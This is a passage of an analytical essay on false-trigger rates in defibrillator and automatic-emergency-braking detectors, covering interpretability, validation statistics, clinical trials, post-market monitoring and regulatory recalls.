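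Readable rules also let doctors change the settings sensibly. *Head-to-Head Comparison of Single- Versus Dual-Chamber ICD Discriminators for Tachyarrhythmia Detection* (2025) suggests that switching the implant to the other set of rules can be reasonable after a wrong shock under one set. Mondal, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Once a saint, now a sinner*, urge doctors to analyse the recording after every therapy, partly to find the limits of the device's rules.

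But PR Logic was wrong even though its rules were readable. The fault was discovered only because a patient had been shocked, and many implants in use at the time had the same rule. The alternative, Medtronic's beat-shape rule, is also unreliable. In a study of that rule used alone, it classified 39.7% of 885 supraventricular episodes as VT. Doctors cured this patient's flutter with a procedure, and he had no further shocks in more than two years, but the procedure didn't correct the rule.

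Formal verification could find some of these faults before release. It proves that a property holds in every case that a mathematical model allows, whereas testing tries a limited number of cases. Abbas, Jang and colleagues (2015) did some of the groundwork in *Model Checking Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillators*. They modelled the heart as a flat grid of cells that pass electricity to their neighbours, and added models of the electrodes and of the detection rules common to the major manufacturers.

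The combined system has infinitely many possible states, but Abbas and colleagues proved that these fall into a finite number of groups whose members behave equivalently. A program could therefore, in principle, check every group for missed, delayed or inappropriate therapy. Because computing the exact groups may be impossible in practice, the researchers offer an approximation, and they describe their results as theoretical. Such a check would also cover only what the simulated heart can do, so it would reveal the PR Logic fault only if the simulation included flutter with that particular timing.

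Engineers can prove less about the learned part of a hybrid system, but they can prove quite a lot about the rest. In a design like the Jewel's, they could treat the forest's output as an arbitrary sequence of "shockable" and "non-shockable" labels, and prove that no sequence leads to a shock without the full warning. That would guarantee the wearer a chance to respond, but it wouldn't show that the forest classifies heart rhythms correctly.

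### Should the model itself be readable?

Rudin argues that designers of high-stakes systems should stop using black boxes and instead, from the start, train models that people can understand. Her example is a list of three if-then rules that an algorithm learned from data on people released from jail. The list uses only age and number of past crimes, yet it predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, a secret commercial tool that needs more than 130 inputs.

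She calls it a myth that accuracy always requires complexity, especially when the inputs are meaningful measurements. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them.

She also rejects the common compromise of adding a second model to explain the first. If the explanation matched the original model perfectly, the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and users don't know which. A heat map can show which part of the input a network used, but not how the network used it.

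*Data over dialogue* (2025) sets out the case against her view. The cardiologist Eric Topol points out that medicine already accepts black boxes, and others add that human minds are opaque too. The philosopher Alex John London concludes that accuracy should take priority over interpretability if they conflict, since patients are the ones harmed by a less accurate model. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) adds that an interpretable model can match a black box, but only after experts have put considerable work into it. It also cites particle physicists who do expect a trade-off between performance and interpretability with neural networks.

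London's principle seems right for a defibrillator. Nobody reads an explanation in the seconds before a shock, and if a missed arrest is 25 times as bad as a wrong shock, a readable detector that misses more arrests would need a large advantage elsewhere. But the principle applies only if readability and accuracy conflict. Rudin's point about repair also still holds, because a wrong shock may recur until someone finds its cause.

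Whether the conflict exists may depend on the model's input. A raw ECG is more like an image, and Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains with images. Heart rate, regularity and beat shape are meaningful measurements, and a simple model that uses them might do as well as a network.

Developers of neural networks often claim that their networks do better than rules on borderline rhythms, where fixed limits seem too crude. Yoon, Hong and Lee (2025), in *Multi-layer perceptron neural network-based algorithm for automatic external defibrillator*, built a network for public defibrillators to overcome this weakness of rule-based detectors. They tested it on nearly 1.5 million segments and report 99.79% accuracy. Their other figures imply that about 3% of those segments were shockable, so a detector that never called for a shock would have been about 97% accurate.

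The network detected 98.7% of VF but only 81.0% of VT, where we would expect many borderline cases. Yoon and colleagues report no separate result for borderline rhythms and no rule-based detector tested on the same segments, so their abstract doesn't support the claim. Their network also receives measurements such as heart rate and beat regularity, and Rudin expects a simpler model to do equally well with inputs of this kind.

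A fair test would run the network, a set of rules and a simple learned model on the same borderline recordings. Because some labels in the test by Siegel and colleagues were disputed, several experts should label each recording independently to establish a credible right answer. The test should also report how often they disagree.

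## Testing the false-trigger rate before and after release

Even a fair comparison on stored recordings can't show how many wrong shocks a device will give in a month of ordinary life. Manufacturers therefore test in stages. They run the detector on clean recordings, then on noisy ones, and sometimes ask people to wear the device with its shock switched off. They may then run a trial with the shock switched on, and they keep counting wrong shocks once the device is on sale.

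### Clean recordings

In 1997 the American Heart Association published performance goals for the detectors in public defibrillators. The FDA still applied them in 2025, when it approved the Jewel patch, whose detector is a random forest. Kestra, a US company, tested its ASSURE defibrillator vest against the same goals. The vest's detection program is proprietary, but the editorial *The wearable cardioverter-defibrillator* (Varma, 2022) describes filters that use signal processing and machine learning. The ASSURE results below come from *A wearable cardioverter defibrillator with a low false alarm rate* (Poole, Gleva and colleagues, 2022).

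| Rhythm | Fewest recordings | Goal | Jewel | ASSURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse VF | 200 | Sensitivity above 90% | 99.5% of 203 | 99.0% of 204 |
| Rapid VT | 50 | Sensitivity above 75% | 100% of 53 | 98.4% of 62 |
| Normal rhythm | 100 | Specificity above 99% | 100% of 135 | 100% of 132 |
| Asystole (no electrical activity) | 100 | Specificity above 95% | 97.0% of 100 | 97.6% of 169 |
| Other non-shockable rhythms | 30 | Specificity above 95% | 100% of 51 | 96.3% of 219 |

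The goals are stricter about wrong shocks than the earlier harm estimates would suggest. If a detector that only just meets them were used on 1,000 collapsed people, 250 of them in coarse VF, it would miss 25 arrests on the first analysis. If each miss delayed the shock by two minutes, about four people would die as a result. It would also give at most 38 wrong shocks, which at H = 0.02 do as much harm as 0.8 deaths.

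Element Science, which makes the Jewel, chose its test recordings well. It collected them separately from the training data, used only one per person, and took them from electrodes placed as they are on the patch. The detector's only false triggers were in asystole, where it called for a shock in 3 of 100 recordings. It also called for a shock in all 133 recordings of fine VF and all 26 of "other VT". The Avive called for a shock less often in these intermediate rhythms. A wearer who stays awake during such a VT may have to use the button to hold back the shock.

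This stage's main weakness is that the signals are too clean. As the Heart Association recommends, Kestra left out of the ASSURE test any recording in which the noise exceeded a quarter of the height of the QRS complex. Yet noise causes most of the false alarms in wearable defibrillators.

### What zero errors can show

The Jewel's detector made no errors in 135 normal rhythms, but its true error rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is p and the recordings are independent, the chance of getting all n right is (1 − p)^n. With 95% confidence, we can rule out any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%:

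(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 135 recordings, the upper limit is 3/135, or 2.2%. The FDA summary gives a lower confidence limit of 98.0% for specificity, which is equivalent to a similar upper limit of 2.0% for the false-trigger rate.

A device that classifies each five-second window with an error rate of 2.2% would give more than 11,000 false verdicts a month. The Jewel almost certainly does far better, but the test can't show it. To show with 95% confidence that a detector gives no more than one false verdict a month, a company would need to test nearly 1.6 million windows without an error.

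Each recording came from a different person, so the result could also come from a detector that is right about almost everyone but always misreads the normal heartbeat of one person in 50. A persistence rule can filter out scattered errors, but it would not stop that person from getting alarms all day. Testers need long recordings from many people to tell whether the errors are scattered or concentrated in a few people.

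Long recordings of ordinary wear take less work to check than their length suggests. Nearly every window is harmless, so experts need to review only those the detector classifies as shockable. This review finds false triggers but not missed events, and finding those requires a separate collection of recordings from real arrests.

The rule of three also works for rates over time. If a device gives no wrong shocks in T patient-months, the true rate could be as high as 3/T. Showing that a device gives fewer than 2 wrong shocks per 100 patient-months would therefore take at least 150 patient-months, even if it gave none in that time.

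### Recordings from real emergencies

Gao, Liu and colleagues, in *Evaluation Of A Shock Advisory Algorithm In An Automated External Defibrillator*, used recordings from 1,619 emergencies that US ambulance services attended with a Philips defibrillator. They don't state in the abstract whether the device's detection program is learned. Three experts labelled each rhythm without knowing the device's output. The device correctly advised a shock in 312 of 324 shockable analyses and wrongly advised one in 3 of 2,205 non-shockable analyses.

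That is an excellent result, but Gao and colleagues excluded 123 analyses because the experts couldn't identify the rhythm or the device had made no decision. Noise can make a rhythm impossible to identify, so these may well have been the hardest cases. Ten wrong decisions among them would have raised the total from 3 to 13.

Noise from chest compressions is much harder to remove. Compressions produce large waves at about two per second, and their frequencies overlap with those of ventricular fibrillation, so a filter that removes the noise also removes part of the signal. Public defibrillators normally prompt the rescuer to stop compressions during analysis. Longer pauses before a shock are associated with lower survival, so several groups have trained models to analyse the heart rhythm during compressions.

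In *Shock Advisory Neural Network for Continuous Detection of Ventricular Fibrillation, Organized Rhythm*, Jekova, Ménétré and colleagues tested a neural network on recordings from defibrillators that the Paris Fire Brigade used in 2017. Two of the five researchers worked for Schiller, the defibrillators' manufacturer. Every second, the network classifies the last ten seconds of signal. The researchers tested it on signal recorded during chest compressions and just after the rescuers had stopped them.

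| | During compressions | Just after |
|---|---|---|
| VF correctly called shockable (393 cases) | 93.1% | 98.1% |
| Rhythms with visible beats wrongly called shockable (2,025 cases) | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Asystole wrongly called shockable (3,979 cases) | 7.1% | 0.8% |

With this mix of rhythms, only about half of the "shock" verdicts made during compressions would be right, compared with 88% of those made just after compressions. A defibrillator that used the network could keep analysing during compressions, but it should confirm a "shock" verdict during a short pause in them.

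The Paris data also show that zero errors in 135 recordings proves little. After ten seconds without compressions, the network still advised a shock in 6 of 527 normal rhythms, or 1.1%. A detector with that error rate has about a one in five chance of making no errors in 135 normal recordings.

### Adding the noise artificially

Real ECG recordings made during chest compressions are scarce, so Lim, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel*, mixed compression noise into clean recordings from 464 people. They took the noise from patients in asystole, whose hearts added almost nothing to the signal. One neural network classifies eight seconds of signal, and a second, trained to favour the first network's answer, checks it. If the second network's answer still differs, the program returns no classification.

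When the noise was as strong as the heart signal, the program's specificity was 99.2 to 99.4% for normal rhythm and 95.5 to 96.2% for other non-shockable rhythms, which met the Heart Association's goals. When the noise was twice as strong, it missed both goals and would shock about one in 70 people with a normal rhythm, up from about one in 150. The test set was too small to judge whether the program met the other three goals. For example, it included only nine people in asystole, and the program was right in about 87 to 91% of their recordings.

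This test may still overstate how well the program works. Lim and colleagues point out that adding noise to a clean recording can't reproduce everything that happens when someone presses on a beating heart. They also created artificial asystole for training and chose its signal strength to match the people in the test set, so the test was not completely blind. Without the artificial asystole and two similar additions to the training data, the program missed the goals at both noise levels.

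The way testers count undecided cases also affects the measured error rates. Lim and colleagues counted them as "no shock", which raises specificity and lowers sensitivity. Leaving these cases out would have raised sensitivity for VF from 98.2% to 99.1% without any change to the program. They note that one commercial system reaches no decision in about 30% of analyses, and that its published accuracy covers only the rest.

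They also cite a 2024 clinical study that tested another commercial program on real recordings made during compressions. The program's specificity was 99.3% or better for rhythms with visible beats but only 86.5% for asystole. When the program detects a shockable rhythm, the device pauses compressions and analyses a cleaner signal before deciding whether to shock.

A defibrillator has little memory, so Lim and colleagues also shrank their model by storing most of its numbers in eight bits instead of 32. This cut its size from 5.15 to 1.45 megabytes. Specificity for normal and other non-shockable rhythms changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, and the model passed and failed the same tests as before.

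Shrinking a model requires a sample of typical signals, and only four of the 4,396 recordings in the first sample were of asystole. The smaller model lost 6.5 points of specificity in asystole and almost nothing elsewhere, so a test of overall accuracy could have missed the damage. A more balanced sample fixed the problem. The best threshold also moved, from 0.70 to 0.66, so a company should set the threshold again after shrinking a model.

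### Wearing the device with the shock switched off

In ACE-DETECT, 130 people who already had an implanted defibrillator wore the ASSURE vest for 30 days. The vest analysed their heart rhythm as usual but could not sound an alarm or give a shock. It only marked when it would have started an alarm. The implants protected the wearers and recorded any arrhythmia that the vest missed.

The vest stored 163 episodes, and experts found VT or VF in four. Of the other 159, 153 contained noise and six were atrial flutter. Three of the 159 would have set off an alarm. Poole and colleagues give a rate of 0.00075 false alarms per patient-day (interval 0.00015 to 0.0036), or 2.3 per 100 patient-months (0.5 to 11).

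The study's goal was far too easy. The ASSURE vest had to give fewer than 0.29 false alarms per patient-day, or two a week, a limit based on what the LifeVest's manufacturer had reported. The ASSURE's rate was almost 400 times lower than that. But existing devices would also have met the goal. *Experience with a Wearable Cardioverter-defibrillator in 436 Patients* (Nägele, Groene and colleagues, 2022) reports that they gave about 3,100 false alarms in 23,527 days of wear, or 0.13 per day.

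The LifeVest also sounds its alarm sooner, after about 16 seconds. In its VT range, the ASSURE detects for 15 seconds and then confirms silently for another 45 before sounding its alarm. Many LifeVest alarms end within seconds, and a long silent check would prevent alarms like these regardless of the detector's quality. The check doesn't delay the shock much, because the ASSURE then gives the wearer only 20 seconds to respond, while doctors often set the LifeVest to allow 60.

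ACE-DETECT found no missed events, but this is weak evidence because there were only four real episodes. A detector that misses half of all arrhythmias would still catch four in a row about one time in 16. Varma adds that the team trained the wearers intensively and phoned them every week, and that real alarms might have led some to stop wearing the vest. Kestra paid for the study and employed three of its 17 authors.

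According to Innolitics' *ASSURE Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillator (WCD) System*, the other human study behind the vest's approval in 2021 was a 13-person test of whether the shock works. Neither study could measure how often people at home would receive a wrong shock. Counting every false alarm in ACE-DETECT as a wrong shock would not solve this, because the study had only about 117 patient-months of wear, too few to show a rate below 2 per 100 even if there had been no false alarms.

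### The Jewel trial: two wrong shocks

The Jewel was tested in a larger trial, with the shock switched on. In 290 people with usable data, the rate of wrong shocks was 0.357 per 100 patient-months. The upper confidence bound was 1.527, below the trial's limit of 2.0, so the device passed.

The FDA summary doesn't give the number of wrong shocks, but we can work it out. For the type of model the trial used, the upper bound depends on the number of events, n:

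upper bound = rate × e^(2.05/√n)

The 2.05 is the number of standard errors for a one-sided 98% bound. One event would put the bound at 7.8 times the rate, two at 4.3 times and three at 3.3 times. The trial's bound was 1.527/0.357, or 4.3 times the rate, so there were two events. *A Patch Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator for Patients at Risk of Sudden Cardiac Arrest* (Hummel, Houmsse and colleagues, 2024) confirms this. The patch gave 11 shocks in nine patients, and reviewers judged nine of the shocks appropriate, leaving two.

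Two events at this rate imply about 560 patient-months of wear. With that much wear, the Jewel would have narrowly passed if it had wrongly shocked four people, but failed if it had wrongly shocked five.

The summary also gives a lower rate, 0.226, calculated by dividing the same two shocks by the time for which doctors had prescribed the patch instead of the time used in the main analysis. Readers who compare devices should check which measure of time a company has used.

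The 98% bound is stricter than the usual 95% because Element Science planned to analyse the data twice, once partway through and once at the end. Two analyses give an unsafe device two chances to pass by luck, so the company split a total error risk of 5% between them, 3% for the first and 2% for the second.

The limit of 2.0 per 100 patient-months was generous. The LifeVest's rate in VEST was 0.372, so a patch with five times that rate could have met the limit, given enough data. At that limit, about 6% of people with a three-month prescription would receive a wrong shock.

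The FDA summary records nine patients with one appropriate shock each, and Hummel and colleagues count nine patients with any shock. If both counts are exact, the two wrong shocks went to patients who also had an appropriate one. A heart that has just been in VT or VF might produce unusual signals, but two cases are too few to tell whether that explains the wrong shocks.

The FDA required a further study after approval, citing the small sample, the rarity of arrhythmias and the use of machine learning. It suggested collecting at least 200 episodes of VT or VF, which would take about 12,400 patient-months at the trial's rate of justified shocks. The study must also report how many false alarms occur, what share the wearers stop, and what share end in a wrong shock.

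### ACE-PAS: 21,612 people

Kestra's post-approval study, ACE-PAS, followed 21,612 people prescribed the ASSURE between November 2021 and July 2025. *Primary Results from the ASSURE WCD Clinical Evaluation Post Approval Study (ACE-PAS)* (Poole, Gleva and colleagues, 2025) reports that 273 of them received at least one wrong shock. The table gives this result in the same unit as the Jewel's and adds the VEST figures from the FDA summary.

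| | Patient-months | Wrong shocks per 100 patient-months | Upper bound | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewel trial | about 560 | 0.36 | 1.53 | 2.0 |
| LifeVest in VEST | – | 0.37 | 0.72 | – |
| ASSURE in ACE-PAS | 41,816 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

All three rates count only a person's first wrong shock, or the people who had one. The ASSURE passed a much stricter limit than the Jewel did, and the ASSURE's limit was based on earlier results for the LifeVest. The Jewel has the lower rate, but its upper bound is twice the ASSURE's and exceeds the ASSURE's limit.

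ACE-PAS needed so many people because the vest's true rate was close to the limit. A study needs nearly 18,000 patient-months to show that a true rate of 0.65 is below a limit of 0.75. If the rate had been half as high, fewer than 2,000 would have been enough.

In its announcement, *Largest Real-World Study of Wearable Defibrillators Confirms Strong Effectiveness and Safety Performance* (MedAxiom, 2025), Kestra stresses that the vest met its goals and that 94% of patients had no false shock alarm. It does not mention that slightly more people received a wrong shock than the 261 who received a justified one.

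The low number of alarms also didn't lead to few wrong shocks. If 6% of patients had a false alarm, that is about 1,300 people, and 273 of them, roughly one in five, received a wrong shock. In the Swiss LifeVest registry, none of the people with alarms received one. That registry includes many brief alarms that would have stopped anyway, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But people who rarely hear an alarm may be less practised at answering it, and 20 seconds is a short time to wake up and find a button.

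Likewise, a higher rate than in VEST doesn't prove that the ASSURE is worse. More than a third of ACE-PAS patients had a history of atrial fibrillation, and people in routine care can differ from volunteers in a trial. It's also unclear from the slides whether the 41,816 months include time from the 5,171 people who were still wearing the vest at the end. If they don't, the true rate is lower than 0.65.

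ACE-PAS can't show how many arrests the vest missed. On its main measure of effectiveness, shocks ended all 303 arrhythmias the vest treated, but that count excludes any arrhythmia the vest didn't detect.

### When to step in

A company shouldn't wait four years to find out that its device gives too many wrong shocks. It can decide in advance how many are too many at each stage. If wrong shocks are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution. Let μ be the number we would expect if the true rate were exactly at the limit, which is the limit multiplied by the patient-months so far. Then:

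chance of k or more = 1 − sum over j from 0 to k − 1 of e^(−μ) × μ^j / j!

The company steps in at the smallest k for which this chance is below 1%. The table uses the ACE-PAS limit of 0.75 per 100 patient-months. With five checks, a device exactly at the limit has at most a 5% chance of setting off the rule by bad luck.

| Patient-months so far | Expected at the limit | Step in at | Chance of reaching this number if the true rate is twice the limit |
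|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 4 | 7% |
| 200 | 1.5 | 6 | 8% |
| 400 | 3 | 9 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 16 | 43% |
| 2,000 | 15 | 26 | 79% |

The last column shows that the rule reacts slowly. A device with twice the permitted rate would wrongly shock about 15 people in the first 1,000 patient-months, and that count would probably still be below the number that triggers action at that check. A company could step in at lower numbers, but it would then step in more often when the device was within the permitted rate.

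The action taken when the limit is crossed matters more than the exact limit. In ACE-PAS, about six people per 1,000 patient-months needed a shock. If each justified shock adds 0.5 to the chance of survival, taking the vest away from everyone for 1,000 patient-months would cause about three more deaths. Leaving it in place at twice the limit would cause 15 wrong shocks, which at H = 0.02 do as much harm as 0.3 deaths. Crossing the limit should therefore lead to an urgent investigation, and perhaps to new patients getting another device, but it shouldn't leave current wearers without protection.

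The Poisson formula also works only if one wrong shock doesn't make another more likely. This is false within a single patient, as the PRAETORIAN patient with 54 wrong shocks shows. Counting patients who were wrongly shocked, instead of counting shocks, solves most of the problem, but the company should track repeated shocks separately because they cause much of the harm.

### Finding the cause of each wrong shock

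Two wrong shocks with the same unfamiliar cause can be more worrying than five with different causes, even if the total is below the limit, so the company needs to trace the cause of each wrong shock. The ASSURE stores the heart signal from two minutes before an episode until a minute after the shock has worked. For a learned detector, the record should also include the model's version, its score for every window, the quality of the electrode contact and any button presses.

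Experts should identify the heart rhythm before they see what the device decided, then find out what failed. The electrodes may have delivered a bad signal, the classifier may have misread a good one, a gate may have let the error through, or the wearer may have slept through the alarm. Each failure needs a different fix. In PRAETORIAN, patients whose clinicians acted on the cause had fewer repeat false triggers.

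False alarms and wrong shocks can have different causes. In *High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators*, atrial fibrillation and other supraventricular rhythms caused only 165 of the 2,901 long false detections, so recognising them perfectly would have removed about 6%. Yet atrial fibrillation was the main cause of wrong shocks in the Heart Failure Optimization study. A company that studied only alarms would improve the electrodes but might not prevent most of the wrong shocks.

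With hand-written rules, an engineer can often find the faulty step by calculation, as the doctors did with PR Logic, but finding the fault in a random forest or neural network requires experiments. Engineers can run the stored signal through the model again with the noise removed or the beats made larger, and see which change reverses the classification. They can then search other patients' recordings for the same pattern to learn how many are at risk, before any of those patients are shocked.

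### Retesting after a software change

A company that retrains its model to fix one error may create others. The most sensitive check is to run the old and new versions on the same stored recordings and look only at the cases where they disagree. Suppose the new version removes 20 false triggers and adds five. If the two versions were equally good, a result at least that favourable to the new one would occur about once in 500 tests, so the improvement is probably real. Someone still has to examine the five new errors, because they may all come from one group of patients. The same comparison on recordings of real arrests shows whether the new version misses more of them.

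The company can't test the new model on the recordings that revealed the fault, because the engineers trained the model on them. The company needs fresh examples of the same problem. It should also test the exact version that will run on the device, after any model compression and with the final threshold.

Tests on stored recordings can still mislead. After Medtronic added Smart Sense, its correction for P waves, to the extravascular implant, wrong shocks fell about as much as a simulation had predicted, but mostly for other reasons. A company should therefore check whether the specific error it tried to fix has become less common.

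It should also report rates separately for each version. beudamed's *P200037 S004*, a copy of an FDA record, shows that the agency approved a change to the ASSURE's design or components in October 2022. The record doesn't show whether the change affected detection. ACE-PAS had been running for nearly a year by then, and its single rate of 0.65 combines patients from before and after the approval.

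US rules now offer a faster route for learned models. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application. Under FDA guidance completed in December 2024, the plan lists the changes the company expects to make, explains how it will retrain and test the model each time, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The published conditions of the Jewel's approval mention no such plan, so a retrained forest would presumably need a separate review.

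For a defibrillator, such a plan would need fixed numerical limits on both wrong shocks and missed arrests, because a rule that allowed any update with fewer wrong shocks would also accept a model that had only become less likely to shock. The plan could require that the new version miss no more of the stored arrests than the old one. It could also require that the new version go first to a limited group of wearers, and that the count of wrong shocks restart from zero.

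## Applying the method to automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when its sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver doesn't react in time. In many cars, a neural network finds the vehicles and people in the camera image, so a learned classifier can trigger the brakes. Engineers call it a false activation when the car brakes and no collision is coming.

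Releasing the brakes can't undo a rear-end collision, but whether one happens depends on the traffic behind. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h brakes at 0.9 g (nine-tenths of the acceleration of gravity) for no reason. After half a second it has lost 16 km/h. If it then releases the brakes, a car following one second behind takes about six more seconds to close the gap, so its driver has time to react. If the first car instead brakes to a stop and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the second car hits it even if both brake equally hard.

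A false activation becomes irreversible over a second or two, and a quick correction can still prevent most of the harm. To estimate that harm, we need to know how many false activations occur and how many of them end in an injury.

### From the camera to the brakes

Jacob (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*, outlines how these systems work. The full chain usually looks like this:

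1. **Detection.** Cameras, often with radar, find objects ahead and measure their distance and speed.
2. **Time to collision.** The program divides the gap by the closing speed. At 100 km/h, a stopped car 50 metres ahead is 1.8 seconds away.
3. **Warning.** The car alerts the driver with a light and a sound.
4. **Partial braking.** Some cars brake gently first.
5. **Full braking.** The car brakes hard if the driver still hasn't reacted.
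6. **Override.** The driver can usually cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator.

The time-to-collision limit is a gate, like a defibrillator's minimum heart rate, because the car won't brake for a distant object however confident the classifier is. The driver's reaction to the warning is another gate. If a system requires both the camera and the radar to detect the object, that is a third. Partial braking is a milder action, like pacing before a shock, and it gives the sensors time to take more readings. The driver's override comes after braking has started, so it can shorten a false activation but not prevent it.

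A car travelling at 100 km/h needs 44 metres to stop at 0.9 g, so it must start braking at full force when it is 1.6 seconds from the obstacle at its current speed. If it waits another 0.3 seconds, it hits the obstacle at 44 km/h. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second provides nine in that time, enough to require several of the network's verdicts to agree. But the nine pictures show almost the same scene, so if the network misclassifies a shadow in one, it will probably do the same in the others.

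Braking late also makes sense because most drivers brake for themselves. Early automatic braking has little benefit and startles drivers who had the situation under control. An activation can therefore be false because it came too early, even when the obstacle is real.

### Confirmed faults and alleged ones

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates reports of false activations. In the first three cases in the table, the manufacturer accepted that there was a safety defect and issued a recall. In the other two, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, which Carrier Management (2024), an insurance news outlet, describes as a required step before the agency can demand a recall.

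| Case | Vehicles | Reports | Alleged crashes | Outcome or stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2021 | 11,704 | – | – | Recall |
| General Motors pickups, 2024 | 55,755 | – | – | Recall |
| Hyundai, 2026 | 421,078 | 376 | 4 | Recall |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | about 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | Engineering analysis opened in 2024 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | Engineering analysis opened in 2025 |

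The Tesla recall is the clearest case that involves a learned model. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846*, a communication failure made the neural networks on one chip run inconsistently and output negative speeds for other vehicles, which could trigger false warnings and braking. Claims Journal (2021) reports that the fault followed a software update to an early-access version of Tesla's driver assistance, and that Tesla uninstalled the update after drivers reported the problem. The trained networks may have been sound, so a test on stored images could have missed the fault.

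*Emergency braking can activate unexpectedly* (2024) explains that the front camera in the General Motors case could detect an obstacle that wasn't there. Software fixes reach cars slowly when owners have to visit a dealer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V133* (2026) shows that about 3,800 of the pickups still lacked the repair two years later.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026) explains that Hyundai's camera software could brake earlier than drivers expected. Hyundai began investigating in January 2025 after an owner's complaint, and confirmed the early braking that June by reproducing it twice in its own cars. Four reports describe a car behind running into the Hyundai, and they allege four injuries.

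Hyundai's remedy is to retune the software so that it brakes closer to when drivers expect. The later threshold could let more real collisions happen. The recall report describes months of track tests but gives no figure for collisions the system would miss with the new setting.

The evidence in the Honda cases is weaker. NHTSA's *EA24002 Open Resume*, which covers the CR-V and Accord, counts 93 injury incidents that may be related to false activations, compared with 47 crashes. At least 46 of the injury incidents therefore involved no reported crash, so hard braking may have directly hurt people inside the car, which releasing the brakes can't undo either.

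Honda suggested that some customers didn't understand the system's limits. Many owners said that dealers couldn't reproduce the problem or told them the braking was normal, and NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) describes the same dispute over the Insight and Passport. In April 2026 the Miami Herald's *Honda Wins 8-Year Phantom Braking Lawsuit Covering CR-V and Accord* reported that a jury had sided with Honda in a class action over some of these cars. Honda had argued that an imperfect system isn't necessarily defective. The verdict settles a legal claim in certain states but doesn't establish how often the cars brake wrongly.

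We can't learn that from complaint totals either. NHTSA's largest collection of reports concerns Tesla's cruise control and more advanced driver assistance, which are separate from AEB. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts 25,900 reports from 695,000 cars, with no crashes or injuries. Only 1,182 of the reports came directly to the agency, and complaints rose when the investigation and an earlier recall were in the news. Typically, the car slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

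Some of Tesla's data was consistent with the company's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Removing a second signal would plausibly increase false triggers, but the agency didn't establish that the switch caused them. It closed the case in June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but said that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists.

### Injuries caused and injuries prevented

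A prevented crash leaves no record, so we have to estimate the benefit. NHTSA projected that its 2024 braking rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, according to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

We can compare it with the CR-V and Accord reports by converting both to a million cars used for a year. The calculation needs four assumptions:

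- The Hondas had been on the road for four years on average, which gives 12 million car-years.
- Owners report one false activation in 100, but report every injury.
- Each car drives 20,000 km a year.
- The projected benefit covers 280 million vehicles, roughly the number of light vehicles in the US.

| Per million cars per year | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports of false activation | 240 |
| False activations | 24,000, or 1.2 per million km |
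| Injury incidents alleged | 8 |
| Injuries prevented | 86 |

On these figures, AEB prevents about 11 injuries for each one it allegedly causes. It also produces about 280 false activations for each injury it prevents. It would therefore do net harm only if more than one false activation in 280 injured someone, and here about one in 3,100 does. The Hyundai reports give a similar injury rate, about 10 per million cars per year, assuming those cars had been in use for a year on average.

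The weakest assumption is that owners report every injury. If they reported only one in ten, the injuries caused would nearly equal the injuries prevented. But NHTSA investigated these Hondas because of the complaints, so the average car probably has fewer false activations. The projection also covers the benefit the stricter rule would add, and probably leaves out much of the benefit of systems already in cars.

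In the threshold formula H/(H + B), H is the chance that a false activation injures someone, about 0.03%, and B is the chance that a justified activation prevents an injury. If B is 10%, which is a guess, the car should brake whenever the probability of a collision is above only 0.3%. But as with the defibrillator, acting at exactly that level would cause about 300 false activations for each correct one, and many owners would switch the system off, so the right threshold is presumably much higher.

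### What the US rule tests

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles per hour, and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It also includes two tests for false activations, which 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* lists. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks. In the other, it passes between two stationary vehicles outside its path.

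A car passes if automatic braking adds less than 0.25 g to any braking by the driver. The standard, as published in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, defines the start of automatic braking as the point where it reaches 0.15 g, so a car can brake slightly for a steel plate and still pass. The gentlest slowdowns in the Tesla complaints, 10 miles per hour over three seconds, average about 0.15 g.

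The two scenarios can catch a system that reliably brakes for steel plates, but little else, and neither can bound the number of false activations per million kilometres. If a car drives over the plate 50 times without braking, the rule of three puts the chance of a false activation below 6% per plate. If a car meets such a plate once every 1,000 km, the true rate could still be as high as 60 per million km from steel plates alone, 50 times the estimate above for all causes. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that truck drivers described other situations to regulators, such as the shadow of an overpass or a guardrail on a bend, and the tests include nothing like them.

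The tests for real obstacles are much more demanding than the two for false activations, which could push manufacturers towards more of them. In NHTSA's preliminary tests, 2025 cars didn't consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. A manufacturer can fix this with better detection, or by making the car brake earlier and on weaker evidence. The second choice would make failures like Hyundai's more common, and the two false-activation tests are too easy to reveal it. John Bozzella, who heads the carmakers' main US trade association, raised a related objection, saying the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers".

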